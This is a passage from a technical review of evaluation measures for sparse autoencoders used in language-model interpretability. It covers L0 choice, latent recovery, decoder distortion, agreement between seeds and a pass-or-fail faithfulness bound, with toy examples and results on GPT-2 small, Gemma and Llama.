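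Measuring output fidelity instead would probably not avoid the problem. In the two-feature example, suppose a token contains both features and a later layer reads both. The layer gets 0.84 and 1.12 from the mixed SAE, close to the true values of 1 and 1. From the correct SAE, it gets 1 for one feature and 0 for the other. The spliced model would therefore probably predict better with the mixed SAE.

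How much this matters in practice depends on whether real SAEs have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most commonly used SAEs do. They propose a score based on how strongly latents that should be inactive overlap with a typical activation. Latents that mix several features overlap with more activations, which raises the score. In the artificial data, the score was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen using this score also gives the best sparse probing results.

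However, a language model may have no single true L0. The toy models' activations were exact sums of perpendicular features, and the SAE had one latent for each. Real activations seem to include dense and curved structure, and the language model may have far more features than the SAE has latents. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the best L0 differed between measures, though 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. Still, the toy models show that more accurate reconstruction at the same L0 is not, by itself, evidence of better latents.

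### When perfect reconstruction is not enough

An SAE can have the right directions and reconstruct an activation exactly but still give the wrong latent values. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at a workshop in April 2026, derives upper and lower bounds on the error in the latents.

An SAE can reconstruct an activation exactly and still identify the wrong features. Consider four feature directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the third and fourth. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents. If the model formed the activation from the first pair and the SAE uses the second, then the SAE's directions, reconstruction and L0 are all correct, but both features it identifies are wrong. An L1 penalty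 would favor the wrong pair here, because its latent values add up to 2, while those of the right pair add up to 2.8.

Such mistakes are less likely when the directions overlap little. This fits the upper bound, in which error comes from overlapping directions and the level of sparsity. The lower bound suggests another source of error, an unstable relationship between the encoder and decoder. A training penalty that encourages consistent latents improved recovery on both artificial and real data.

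Conversely, a latent can have the right direction but be active at the wrong times. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that recovering a feature's direction does not in general guarantee recovering when it is active, or vice versa. In the two-feature example above, the mixed SAE has a latent with exactly the right direction for A, but it is active on only one in seven tokens that contain A. A measure that compares only directions would give this latent a perfect score.

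The encoder is partly responsible in real SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that searching for latent values separately for each activation improved both the values and the reconstruction. It also found, on artificial data, that SAEs were closer to the true features when training runs with different random seeds agreed. Agreement on directions correlated with recovery of the true directions at 0.90, and agreement on latent values correlated with recovery of the true values at 0.99.

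Agreement between seeds is therefore a promising test for real models, where nobody knows the true features. It also detects problems that squared error misses. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes cases with limited training where the reconstruction error seemed to have settled while the decoder directions from different runs were hardly more alike than random ones. But agreement doesn't prove that latents are correct. If the training loss favours a particular mixture of features, as it does when L0 is too low, every run may learn the same wrong latents.

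### Preserving what a classifier can read

Two proposals from 2026 try to measure more directly whether a reconstruction preserves what matters. One of them, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, adds a term called decoder distortion to the training loss. For each target, the method uses ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to fit one predictor from the activations and another from the reconstructions. The distortion is the squared difference between their predictions, summed over many targets.

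The paper proves that squared error and L0 don't determine this distortion for each target. Its proof uses just two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two reconstructions of them:

- SAE 1 returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1).
- SAE 2 returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5).

Both SAEs have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation. Suppose we fit a predictor that should return 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, with a penalty that pulls its weights towards zero. With the right choice of penalty, the predictor returns 0.5 for the first activation when fitted to the original activations. It still returns 0.5 when fitted to SAE 2's reconstructions, but it returns 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, when fitted to SAE 1's. For the opposite target, SAE 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, so which SAE is better depends on the target.

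However, the distortion can't replace squared error. If an SAE rotated every activation in the same way, the distortion would be zero because newly fitted predictors could adjust to the rotation, but the model's later layers could not.

On GPT-2 small, the method reduced the distortion by about 11% on average, but unevenly. In three pairs of SAEs trained with and without the extra term, the term made most of a set of random targets easier to read, but made 9% to 10% of them harder to read. Splicing in the SAEs trained with the term also gave a KL divergence 1% to 3% lower than splicing in the ordinary ones.

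Despite this improvement in the average, the new SAEs did worse than the ordinary ones on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small got 99.7% of the test prompts right. Accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. In a separate test on one pair of SAEs for Pythia 160M, classifiers that used up to five latents detected concepts no better with the new SAE than with the ordinary one, and slightly worse when they used five.

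The method assumes that linear predictors are the right test and, by default, that every possible target matters equally. A researcher can give some targets more weight, and on an artificial dataset this reduced the distortion for those targets by 25% without increasing squared error. But the researcher must know in advance which targets to preserve. The main results also come from only one layer of one small model.

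### Certifying that an SAE is faithful

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a pass-or-fail test. They use the spliced model to calculate an upper bound on the *original* model's expected loss on new text. The SAE passes if this bound is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability. Apart from corrections for the limited amount of test text, the bound is

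*L*(spliced) + *g* + Δη,

where *g* is the average absolute change in loss from splicing. To obtain η, they first run the SAE on a separate set of texts and record every latent it uses. Then η is the share of test sequences that need a latent outside this set. Δ is the largest change in loss that is possible, and *L*(spliced) is the loss when the SAE may use only the recorded latents.

SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all passed with a few thousand test sequences. For Llama, the result depended strongly on the layer. The table gives losses in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats) and the bound as it would be with unlimited test text. Uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits.

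| Layer | Loss increase from splicing | Same most probable token | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 1% | 26.3 | Fail |
| 16 | 5.4 | 18% | 17.0 | Fail |
| 20 | 3.4 | 36% | 12.5 | Pass |
| 24 | 2.6 | 47% | 10.7 | Pass |
| 30 | 0.9 | 67% | 7.2 | Pass |

Later layers did better because errors there caused a smaller disturbance right after the splice, and because the remaining layers amplified them less. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small.

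The threshold for passing is very low. The bound includes the damage from splicing twice, in *L*(spliced) and in *g*. The intact Llama model had a loss of 5.29 bits, so an SAE whose latents had all appeared before would pass if it raised the loss by less than about (16.97 − 5.29)/2 = 5.8 bits. At layer 20, the SAE passed even though the spliced model agreed with the original's most probable token only 36% of the time. Uniform guessing is a weak threshold for the same reason that zero ablation is a weak baseline for loss recovered. Almost any working model does better, so failing the test is much more informative than passing it.

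The guarantee also applies only to text like the test text, randomly sampled sequences of 32 tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal averaged the model's predictions with uniform guessing to keep the loss bounded. They also kept only the largest latent values for each token, usually 64, regardless of the rule the SAE had learned. This change may have caused some of the damage at early layers. They acknowledge that the test covers only predictions, not whether the latents are interpretable or play the role in the model that a researcher assigns to them.

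### Choosing a measure for each use

A researcher who wants to find a concept needs one or a few good latents, not an accurate reconstruction of everything else. Sparse probing on many datasets is the best-supported measure for this, and absorption shows whether a latent misses some of the cases it should cover. It also helps to check that the latent recurs in SAEs trained with other seeds. If the researcher also wants to change the model's behaviour, RAVEL is more relevant because it tests interventions. Any of these results needs a comparison with a simpler method. As Chanin notes, earlier studies found that ordinary classifiers trained directly on activations beat SAE-based ones, and that prompting steered models better than SAEs did.

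Even when an SAE is used to find concepts, the loss increase from splicing is a useful warning. A large increase means the SAE has lost something the model uses, so failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Circuit tracing requires accurate activations and correct latents as well as the right output. The most relevant measure of accuracy is the share of the effect that passes through error nodes on the prompts under study. A low average KL divergence on web text is not a substitute, as the decline on indirect object identification shows. Even a circuit with little error can mislead if its latents mix several features, because a researcher may then mislabel a node. Changing the latents in the original model and checking whether the predicted effect occurs tests both the circuit and the labels.

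When reconstructions replace parts of a model, the effect on the model's output should count most. This can be measured by the KL divergence from the original model and the increase in loss, with every replacement active at once and on the kind of text the model will process, along with accuracy on tasks that matter to the user. If the replacement only has to do the same job, how it does so matters less, and fine-tuning on the output is an obvious choice. If researchers want to study the new model in place of the original, they also need to compare activations at later layers and the effects of interventions, because two models can agree on ordinary text and still respond differently when someone changes a latent.
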